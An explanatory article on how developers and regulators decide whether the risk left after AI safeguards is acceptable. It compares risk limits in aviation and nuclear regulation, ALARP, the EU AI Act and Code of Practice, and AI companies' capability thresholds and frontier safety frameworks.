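# Judging whether the risk left after AI safeguards is acceptable

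## What it means to accept a remaining risk

Organizations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems add safeguards, such as filters that block harmful answers, limits on who may use a system, or staff who check its output. Safeguards rarely remove a risk completely. Before a system goes into use, the organizations that build AI models (developers) and those that use them (deployers) have to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Regulators and engineers in aviation, chemicals and nuclear power have faced the same decision for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

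Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it similarly in *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, including welcome effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, counts only the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the safety definition for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.

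If benefits count as part of the risk, a profitable product can appear low-risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) include only harm in their estimate of risk. Benefits count afterwards, when someone chooses how much risk to accept.

Inherent risk is the risk a system poses before anyone applies safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. A safeguard, often called a "mitigation" or "control", is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. Insurance is not a safeguard because it moves the cost of a harm to someone else without making the harm less likely or less severe. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organization is willing to bear to achieve its aims. An acceptance criterion turns that tolerance into a rule, fixed in advance, that separates acceptable from unacceptable residual risk, such as "No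 more than €1 million of expected harm a year." A statement like "We have a low appetite for privacy breaches" expresses a tolerance but is too vague to be used to fail a system.

NIST defines risk tolerance as an organization's readiness to bear risk, but it also notes that residual risk directly affects end users and communities. The people who decide how much risk to bear are often not the people who bear it. Koessler and colleagues therefore set aside business risks, such as lawsuits and lost reputation, and apply their limits to harm to society.

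### The risk management loop

Standards differ in how they divide the work, but the procedure is much the same everywhere. Ziosi and colleagues describe five stages, which break down into these steps:

1. Set the criteria. The organization defines the system, its users and its setting, and writes down how much risk it will accept.
2. Identify the ways in which the system could cause harm, through ordinary use and through misuse.
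3. Analyse each one by estimating its likelihood and severity.
4. Compare the estimates with the criteria.
5. Reduce any risk that is too high, by adding safeguards or changing the system.
6. Reassess the risk with the safeguards in place.
7. Accept the residual risk, go back to step 5, or stop.

The criteria come first because a team that has spent months on a product and already knows its estimated risk will find it easy to settle on a limit just above the estimate. Koessler and colleagues list protection against this kind of motivated reasoning among the advantages of setting a limit beforehand. They also concede that such a limit creates an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Some of the pressure therefore moves to step 3.

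Mistakes in step 2 are the hardest to notice later, because nobody estimates an unlisted harm or checks it against a criterion. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier AI are still immature and that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

Stopping has to be a real option at step 7. Otherwise, the loop can only end in approval, however many rounds it takes. NIST advises that when a system presents unacceptable risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring, development and deployment should cease safely until the organization can manage the risk.

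### A worked example

Suppose a company's AI assistant answers 2 million questions a year. One answer in 10,000 causes harm, and each harmful answer costs the person who relied on it €10,000. That makes 200 harmful answers and an inherent risk of €2 million a year. The company has set its limit at €1 million a year, so it cannot release the assistant as it stands.

It adds a filter. If the filter catches 80% of harmful answers, 40 get through and the residual risk is €0.4 million, well inside the limit. If it catches only 40%, 120 get through, the residual risk is €1.2 million, and the company must improve the filter or hold the assistant back. The verdict flips at 50%. In general:

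residual risk = answers per year × share that are harmful × harm per harmful answer × share the filter misses

The decision depends on how accurate the inputs are. With the filter that catches 80%, any one of the first three inputs could be two and a half times as large before the residual risk reached €1 million. But errors in several inputs multiply. If the volume, the harm rate and the cost per harm are each 40% higher than the company thought, the residual risk is about €1.1 million and the assistant fails. None of those errors would be surprising on its own.

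Some inputs are also easier to know than others. The company can count answers, though next year's number is a forecast. The harm rate is harder to measure, because a test on 10,000 answers would turn up one harmful answer on average, and more than a third of such tests would turn up none. The €10,000 figure is a judgement about what happens to people after the chat ends. The filter's catch rate comes from tests, so its accuracy depends on how closely the test questions resemble real ones. The limit is a choice, and halving it to €500,000 would raise the catch rate the company needs from 50% to 75%.

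Acceptability can also depend on whether the harm comes from many small incidents or a few large ones. Suppose that one answer in 2 million causes harm, and that it costs €2 million. The inherent risk is still €2 million a year, the 80% filter again reduces the average to €0.4 million, and the assistant again passes. But in about 18% of years at least one such answer gets past the filter, and that year's harm is at least twice the limit. If the same average came from 40 small harms a year, the total would practically never exceed the limit. Whether the rare disaster is acceptable depends on whether "€1 million a year" refers to the average or to any single year, and the company has to specify which. Koessler and colleagues allow both kinds of limit: a threshold can be a single pair of likelihood and severity values, such as an expected value, or a series of pairs that allows less probability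 as the harm grows.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The best-known graduated limit on risk comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of transport airplanes, sorts system failures by severity and sets a maximum probability for each class.

| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour, by order of magnitude |
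| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | 1 in 1 billion |

The limit of one in a billion applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, though people often quote it as the permitted rate of crashes. The figure dates from the 1960s, when British officials certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from faults in the design of aircraft systems, which gave a ceiling of one in 10 million for all such faults together. Analysing every hazard to prove that the total stayed below the ceiling was impractical, so they assumed that an airplane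 has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one in a billion.

Under the guidance, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability, and meeting the numerical limit is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because airplanes designed using them and the same fail-safe principles have proved acceptably safe in service. It does not require a probability where it cannot work one out. For example, emergency evacuations vary so much that the FAA exempts some cabin safety equipment from the probability rules and instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. This precedent is relevant to AI because estimates of severe risk are still so unreliable that Koessler and colleagues advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds,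 which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

British nuclear regulation starts from an individual's risk of death. Koessler and colleagues report that this risk, for a member of the public, is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. They give both figures per plant-year, which appears to be a mistake, because the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, states its criteria as an individual's risk of death per year. Those criteria appear in HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, and come from its general policy document, *Reducing risks, protecting people*. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes its own framework as consistent with that policy document. The 1 in 10,000 limit covers all the hazards a person faces from the activity, so an operator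 has to divide it up before applying it to a single accident scenario, much as the Concorde officials divided theirs.

The choice of unit determines whether a limit gets stricter as use or exposure grows. A limit per flight hour stays the same however many airplanes are flying, but a limit on one person's yearly risk gets stricter, in effect, as that person's exposure grows. For the assistant, a limit of €1 million a year on 2 million answers equals €0.50 an answer. If use grows to 6 million answers a year, the filtered assistant still causes €0.20 of harm per answer, well within the per-answer limit, but its yearly harm reaches €1.2 million, which exceeds the yearly limit.

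### As low as reasonably practicable

Risk in the wide band between the two British nuclear figures is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under HSE's approach, an operator whose risk is above the upper limit must reduce it almost regardless of cost. In the middle band, the operator must show, for its own case, that it has done everything reasonably practicable, and it should show this more thoroughly where the risk is higher. Below that band, it can usually rely on established codes and good practice, provided these are up to date and relevant to the operation.

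"Reasonably practicable" is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. According to UKOPA (2025), an association of British pipeline operators, an operator may leave out a safety measure only when its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose the €1 million in the example is an upper limit of this kind, and a second filter would halve the remaining €0.4 million, preventing €200,000 of harm a year. A company making an ordinary comparison would refuse to pay €250,000 a year for the filter. Under ALARP it would probably have to pay, because €250,000 is not grossly disproportionate to €200,000. If the filter cost €5 million a year, the company could presumably decline.

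There is no clear point at which a safeguard's cost becomes grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* acknowledges that the guidelines do not define "gross" and suggests looking at what others did in comparable circumstances. That works tolerably well for pipelines, which have a long record of practice. AI developers have far fewer cases to compare themselves with, and if all their competitors do little, they can meet this standard by doing little too.

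ALARP also needs the upper limit on risk. Without it, a developer could apply every affordable safeguard to a very dangerous system, show that nothing more was practicable, and go ahead. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that when robots keep learning after release, the remaining risk is not acceptable just because designers have used every available method. The risk must also be limited and justified, and the assessment must stay open to revision. This seems right, and it applies to the assistant too. If the best filter on the market catches only 40% of harmful answers, the residual risk is still €1.2 million.

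### What AI rules require

Neither of the main general texts on AI risk gives figures like those used in aviation or nuclear power. NIST states that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It says organizations should follow the limits already set by law or their sector and, where there are none, define a reasonable tolerance themselves. NIST adds that until the difficulties of specifying tolerances for AI are resolved, there may be settings where a risk management framework cannot readily be applied. The current version of the framework dates from 2023, and a revision is under way.

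The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and it goes further on procedure. Its risk management rules, set out in the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 9*, cover "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and AI built into regulated products. Article 9(5) requires safeguards that reduce risk until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". The overall risk must be judged too because risks that are acceptable individually can add up to an unacceptable total. If an assistant had three separate hazards, each leaving €0.4 million of expected harm, each hazard would fall within a €1 million limit, but the total expected harm would be €1.2 million.

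The Act sets no level at which a risk becomes acceptable and no unit for measuring risk. Article 9(8) comes closest, by requiring testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are defined beforehand and suited to the system's purpose. The provider, the Act's term for the company that places the system on the market, chooses the thresholds. Under Article 9(3), the provider must address only risks that it can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information.

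The high-risk rules, including Article 9(5), do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. One reason for the delay was that harmonised standards, the technical documents providers can follow to be presumed compliant, were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared by then, and the rest were still in development. For now, a provider preparing for Article 9(5) has to choose its own level of acceptable risk.

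## Setting a limit on acceptable risk

A company that chooses its own level of acceptable risk also has to decide how to write it down. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe two ways in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They prefer a limit that combines a probability, a severity and a period of time, such as less than a 1% chance of $100 million in economic damage per year. Alternatively, the company can describe a harmful event in words and put a number only on its probability. Their example allows no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

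A limit in money or deaths lets a company add up different hazards and compare them. Describing the harm in words is a stopgap for when its severity is hard to quantify, and Campos and colleagues want the field to move to fully numerical limits in the long term. People can disagree about whether an event described in words has happened. For example, if an attacker used a chatbot to translate a technical manual and then cut off the power to one street for an hour, they could disagree about whether the model enabled damage to critical infrastructure. The company has to settle such questions before it picks the probability. It also has to pick the probability carefully, because a 10% chance every year amounts to about a 65% chance over ten years. Campos and colleagues use the 10% figure only to illustrate the form of a limit.

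### From a limit to something measurable

Neither form is much use from day to day, because developers can't directly measure the current chance of an attack on the power grid. Campos and colleagues therefore translate the tolerance into two kinds of measurement. Key risk indicators are proxies for the risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and key control indicators are proxies for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks. The developer sets paired thresholds, so that if the model scores above a certain level, the filter must block at least a certain share of harmful requests.

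The assistant in the worked example answers 2 million questions a year, and its €1 million limit allows at most 100 harmful answers to get past the filter. If the model produces one harmful answer in 10,000, the filter must catch 50% of them, as before. At one in 5,000 it must catch 75%, and at one in 1,000 it must catch 95%. Any two of the limit, the harm rate and the catch rate determine the third, so the company can also start from the filter. If the best filter on the market catches 80%, the company can only use a model that produces at most one harmful answer in 4,000.

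Few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so Campos and colleagues think that developers of frontier models usually have to take the strength of their safeguards as given and adjust the capability of their models instead. If a developer cannot reach the required level of safeguards, they say, it must pause development until it can.

The arithmetic is easy in the assistant example because it assigns a cost to each harmful answer. For a frontier model, the developer needs a risk model, which describes the steps from the AI system to the harm and, where possible, estimates each one. Campos and colleagues suggest asking specialists, for instance, which security task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. A score on a test built from such tasks could be interpreted in terms of harm, unlike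 an ordinary benchmark score. The developer can do most of this work before the final training run. Afterwards, it only has to measure the finished model and search for dangers it had not foreseen.

### How rarely developers state a limit

When Campos and colleagues wrote in 2025, no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance in either form. Each developer still had one in effect, because it accepted whatever risk its safeguards left, but outsiders could not tell how much risk that was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that an explicit limit would also make any later weakening of it visible.

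Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit focused on AI risk management, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies. These frameworks are the policies that developers publish on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most advanced models. The researchers used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries, which cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. For each company and criterion, the researchers recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

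All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Companies often wrote thresholds using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which would allow standards to fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. Ziosi and colleagues similarly find that emerging safety practices for frontier AI are often inconsistent with established risk management.

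The scores depend on the criteria, which Stelling and colleagues took from the framework by Campos and colleagues. Three people, including Campos, worked on both papers. A company that manages risk differently could score badly without being careless. The scores also cover only written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

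A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so inexperience across the industry cannot explain all of the shortfall. Companies have the least to copy from one another in risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes tolerances. Matching the best there would give a score of only 39%, compared with 75% for governance.

The most recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks. It was published in July, with evidence up to 3 June, and covers nine companies and 37 indicators. One indicator is whether a company turns an abstract risk tolerance into measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses. The seven outside experts who did the grading graded whole domains, not single indicators, so no company has a grade for risk tolerance alone.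 For safety frameworks overall, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Of the four companies that have published no framework of their own, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The index is only partly independent of the work of Stelling and colleagues, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence.

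OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet new legal requirements, includes risks of more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage. Those figures closely match the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. xAI's figures are 100 deaths or $1 billion. Google DeepMind distinguishes severe harm from significant harm but does not describe either in detail.

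All of these describe severity. None of the companies also gives a maximum acceptable probability, so each has stated at most one of the two parts of a risk tolerance. For example, OpenAI says that an attack killing several thousand people would count as severe, but not whether it would accept a 1% chance of one, or a 0.001% chance.

### Capability thresholds

Developers rely instead on capability thresholds. When Anthropic (2026) introduced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it explained that it had built the original 2023 policy on if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help create dangerous weapons, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The table compares the frameworks in force at four developers in June 2026, based on the Future of Life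 Institute's summaries.

| Developer | Levels | How the developer judges whether a model has reached one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | High: the model could increase the risk of severe harm by existing routes. Critical: it could open up new routes. | Descriptions in words, with a more numerical one for the Critical level in AI research. No clear link to particular tests. |
| Anthropic | Two tiers each for cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and sabotage or loss of control. | Descriptions in words, plus a partly numerical rule for automated research. |
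| Google DeepMind | Tracked levels signal a risk of significant harm, and critical levels a risk of severe harm. Alert thresholds come slightly before the critical levels. | Descriptions in words, with early-warning tests for specific threats. |
| Meta | Moderate or lower, High, and Critical, depending on how far the system could contribute to a catastrophic scenario. | Benchmark scores for some cyber risks, and a mix of numbers and words for loss of control. No published threshold scores for chemical and biological risks. |

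OpenAI requires security controls and safeguards against misuse and misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions) for a model that reaches its High level. It requires a halt to development at the Critical level. When a model reaches a critical level at Google DeepMind, the company supplements its tests with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

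Meta's levels are the closest of the four to a measure of risk. Meta rates a system as Critical if, for example, it could uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the danger in the planned deployment. The same model could therefore be placed in different levels depending on how Meta planned to release it. For loss of control, Meta considers what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Its cyber rules are the most concrete. A model that stays below a set score on a suite of simple hacking challenges counts as moderate or lower, and a model that exceeds that score is tested on a harder suite.

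However, putting a number on a capability threshold does not make it a risk tolerance. xAI has set numerical thresholds for biological and chemical misuse and for loss of control, and applies them to the risk left after safeguards. But according to the Future of Life Institute, xAI does not tie these numbers to any threat scenario, and its framework does not link a breach to a decision about release.

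### Why ability is not risk

Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. The chance of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out, what resources they have, whether they can access the model, and how well prepared society is. Suppose a model raises a group's chance of succeeding at a certain attack from 1% to 3%. If ten groups try each year, the model adds one successful attack every five years on average. If 100 groups try, it adds two a year. The model's capabilities are the same in both cases, so it would fall on the same side of any capability threshold.

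A capability threshold can be too strict as well as too lax. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. A company that reasons like this may hold back a useful model even though very few attackers could access it. Thresholds for different capabilities can also imply very different levels of risk. If a company's biology threshold corresponded to one expected death a year and its hacking threshold to 50, it would probably be spending its safety budget badly, but nobody could see this from the thresholds.

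Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from a limit on risk. The developer sets the limit, maps the ways a model could lead to harm, and then looks for the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. The map also helps the developer identify safeguards that would bring the risk back down. A developer that has never stated a limit cannot complete this procedure, and outsiders cannot check whether its thresholds are in the right place.

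Some rules use a cruder proxy, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues accept this as a first filter because computation is easy to measure and forecast, but they would not use it to decide whether a model may go ahead.

### The zone of ambiguity

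Capability thresholds are attractive mainly because capability is easier to measure than risk, though it has still proved hard to measure. Anthropic reports that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. In some cases, a model had clearly approached a threshold, but the company remained substantially unsure whether the model had crossed it.

Its example is biology, where Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly and easily. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low. That argument was simple when models failed the tests, because a model that does not know the biology is unlikely to be much help with a biological weapon. But passing the tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either, because building a weapon also takes materials, time and practical skill, which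 quick knowledge tests do not measure.

To get better evidence, Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial (one involving hands-on laboratory work). The results were also ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A finding that a model was dangerous would probably hold for its more capable successors, but a reassuring result would not carry over, and a company that wants to release its newest model needs a reassuring result.

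Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It responded by taking precautions as if the model had crossed the threshold. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards for the relevant models, aimed mainly at people with modest resources who might seek chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says the burden on its operations was reasonable, but doubts that the same will be true at higher levels. It cites a report by the research organization RAND that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Treating every doubtful case as a crossing works only while the company can build the safeguards required above the threshold.

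In February 2026 Anthropic restructured its policy to separate the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever other companies do from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. It gives three reasons: the ambiguity had weakened the public case for action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it would struggle to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

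The Future of Life Institute calls the change a "walk-back on pause commitments" and recommends that Anthropic reverse it. It finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approach a red line. Anthropic's description of the evidence is candid and seems plausible. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in continuing development, and a limit gives little protection if the company can revise it when its models come close to it.

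### Arguments over numerical limits

With a numerical limit on risk, Anthropic would have known how sure it needed to be before going ahead, though it still would not have known how dangerous its models were. Koessler and colleagues give arguments for and against such limits.

The main argument for a limit on risk is that it concerns harm to society directly, so a company cannot end up guarding against a harmless ability. A company can also measure different risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and so divide its safety effort consistently between, say, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues admit that risk estimates alone would achieve this. But a limit ties the estimate to a decision, which makes it harder for a company to commission an estimate and then ignore it. A limit also guards against motivated reasoning, as any criterion fixed in advance does.

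Numerical limits also suit a technology that changes quickly. A regulator that prescribes particular safeguards may lock in ones that turn out to be premature, while a limit on risk lets companies find the cheapest way to meet it. But the regulator then has to check each company's risk estimates case by case, and may need to produce its own.

The most serious objection is that nobody can yet estimate severe AI risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues agree, and conclude that for now a limit should inform decisions without determining them. If the estimated risk exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, which could have a veto, or run further tests with outside evaluators.

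Another objection is that general-purpose AI resembles electricity, in that people can use it in countless ways that its makers cannot foresee or be expected to prevent. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law already handles this problem, since causing a harm is not enough by itself to make someone liable. Regulators would have to specify which effects count. They suggest that the case for a limit is strongest where a single event could do large-scale harm and no downstream developer could be held accountable instead.

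There is also an incentive to produce low estimates. To counter it, Koessler and colleagues suggest using more assessors, including outsiders, and dividing the work among them. For a biological attack, different people could each estimate how much a model helps with one step: forming the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it for use or releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step has less opportunity to bias the total downward.

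The last objection is that setting a limit requires value judgments on which society may never agree, such as how much a life is worth, how much future generations matter and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues have a good answer, which is that companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a model, even if they never state what probability of disaster they accept.

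Their answer to the problem of unreliable estimates is weaker. They would let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates show to be too lax, if the capability brings substantial benefits or the company has good reasons to distrust the estimates. A company that wants to release a model can usually find such reasons. One of the main arguments for a limit was that it would prevent motivated reasoning, but it does little to prevent it if the company can set the limit aside. Giving the board or a regulator a veto would help if they were willing to use it.

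### Choosing the number

Most regulators in other industries seem to have copied their limits from one another. Many use the same limit for one person's risk of death, one in a million per year. They agree far less about accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million per year, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion per year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. An AI developer looking to borrow a limit for such accidents would therefore find figures that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

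Some regulators have looked instead at the risks that people already accept in activities such as driving. Few have systematically weighed costs against benefits, but shipping regulators have. They calculated how much economic benefit aviation produces per death, measured by company revenue, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because many of its possible benefits, such as basic scientific advances, may never appear in anyone's revenue.

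The right limit also depends on how many hazards it covers. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, roughly the same total. A developer that sets separate limits for biological weapons and cyberattacks should likewise make each one stricter than a single limit covering both.

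The limit also needs a time period. A 12-month period would fit the business year, but it would leave out a biological weapon that took someone several years to develop with a model's help. If a risk already exists without the new system, the developer has to specify whether the limit applies to the whole risk or only to the marginal risk, which is the part the system adds.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

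The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer than most rules to requiring a stated limit. Its safety provisions apply to models that pose systemic risk, not to the high-risk systems covered by Article 9 of the AI Act. Developers sign the code voluntarily, and Stelling and colleagues explain that they can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Measure 4.1, signatories commit to setting clear, measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each systemic risk they identify. They must explain how they use these thresholds to decide whether to accept a risk, and justify why their approach ensures safety. They must also apply safety margins to allow for uncertainty and possible safeguard failures. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that keep the risk acceptable throughout the model's life.

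A safety margin is a gap between the estimated risk and the limit. In the worked example, errors of 40% each in volume, harm rate and cost per harm together multiplied the risk by about 2.7. To allow for such errors under its €1 million limit, the company should accept an estimate of no more than about €364,000. The filter that catches 80% of harmful answers leaves an estimated risk of €400,000, so it fails once the company applies the margin, and the company would need a filter that catches about 82%.

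Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are a similar margin, measured in ability instead of money. They are slightly below the critical levels, to warn the company that a model may reach one before the next round of assessment. The right size for the margin depends on how fast models improve and how long the tests take. If better models appear before a laboratory trial ends, the margin has to cover the improvement during the trial.

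The Code lets each signatory choose its own thresholds, including vague ones. In its compliance framework, Anthropic says that whether a residual risk is acceptable depends on the scale and probability of the harm and its potential consequences. It decides this by reviewing risk tiers that, it says, "incorporate appropriate safety margins". The tiers, shown in the table, describe capabilities in words, so an outsider could not use them to calculate how much risk Anthropic would accept or how wide its margins are.

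American state laws require less. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but not to say how much risk is acceptable. California can also fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty may discourage developers from making precise commitments, because breaches of those are easier to detect.

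### Who should set the limit

Campos and colleagues believe regulators should in principle set the tolerance through a democratically legitimate process, as they do in aviation. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate choice. The people who would suffer from an AI disaster have no say in a company's internal policy, and the company profits from the release.

Risk also adds up across developers. If five developers each kept to a limit of a 10% yearly chance of enabling an attack on critical infrastructure, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be about 41%, assuming the risks were independent. To control the total risk, someone has to set a combined limit and divide it among the developers, and no single developer has the authority to do that.

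The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), concluding that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The report lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, and another is the government's lack of powers to restrict or halt a deployment.

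Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it is not a regulator and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public and company assessments of a model differ. If the institute judged a risk too high and the developer disagreed, the developer could go ahead.

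The committee opened its inquiry in October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said in the UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

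There are practical arguments for letting companies set the limit. They know what their models can do and how people use them. Koessler and colleagues stress how much effort and expertise a regulator would need to verify that companies comply with a limit on risk. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that the government cannot manage AI safety without assembling the right skills. It also notes that American and Chinese firms, outside British jurisdiction, build most of the leading models. A British limit would not directly control how those firms train their models.

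Companies can also act sooner than governments. Anthropic complains that governments have moved slowly on AI safety and that policy has shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The British government had not committed to a law by September, two months before the committee's report, when Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to the committee promising only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

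These arguments bear more on who should estimate the risk than on who should decide how much is acceptable. A developer's knowledge of its model is a good reason to have it estimate the risk and choose the safeguards, but that knowledge gives it no special insight into how many deaths the public should tolerate. Even when estimating the risk, the developer has only part of the information, because governments hold the intelligence on who might attack, with what means, and where society is vulnerable.

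In one arrangement that Koessler and colleagues describe, the regulator sets the limit on risk, and each company sets the capability thresholds that it expects will keep its models within that limit. The regulator can demand the reasoning behind the estimates, for instance in a safety case. It still needs its own technical staff to tell sound estimates from ones that merely suit the company.

Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want each developer to set and document its own risk tolerance, after consulting the public and any regulators who can offer guidance. A developer whose tolerance differs significantly from the norms in other industries would have to justify the difference, for example with a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

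## Comparing a system with the risk that already exists

A developer that cannot settle on a total amount of acceptable risk may still be able to judge the marginal risk, the part its model adds. It estimates the risk with the new system and its safeguards in use, estimates the risk in a comparison case, called the baseline, and subtracts:

marginal risk = risk with the system − risk in the baseline case

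The acceptance criterion then limits the increase in risk instead of the total risk. Koessler and colleagues prefer this kind of criterion where AI worsens an existing risk, such as cyberattacks. They would state the increase as an absolute amount, because percentages can mislead. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Why the difference can be easier to judge

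Catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and leave little data, so any estimate of their absolute probability is uncertain. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that comparing risks can still be meaningful. For example, researchers can give one group of novices an AI model and another group only the internet, set both the same task, and compare the results. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends such "human-uplift" studies to measure what a model contributes.

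Comparing a system with existing risk still leaves uncertainty about how much harm the system would add. An uplift study can show that a model triples the chance that an attempt succeeds, but the number of extra successful attacks per year also depends on how many people try.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with a scenario without language models and estimates each step from past frequencies, case studies and incident reports, with expert review. It then makes a second estimate that includes the model, and the difference between the two is the marginal risk. This method works for crimes with a long record, but it does not work in the same way for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because that risk does not exist without AI and so there is no baseline to subtract.

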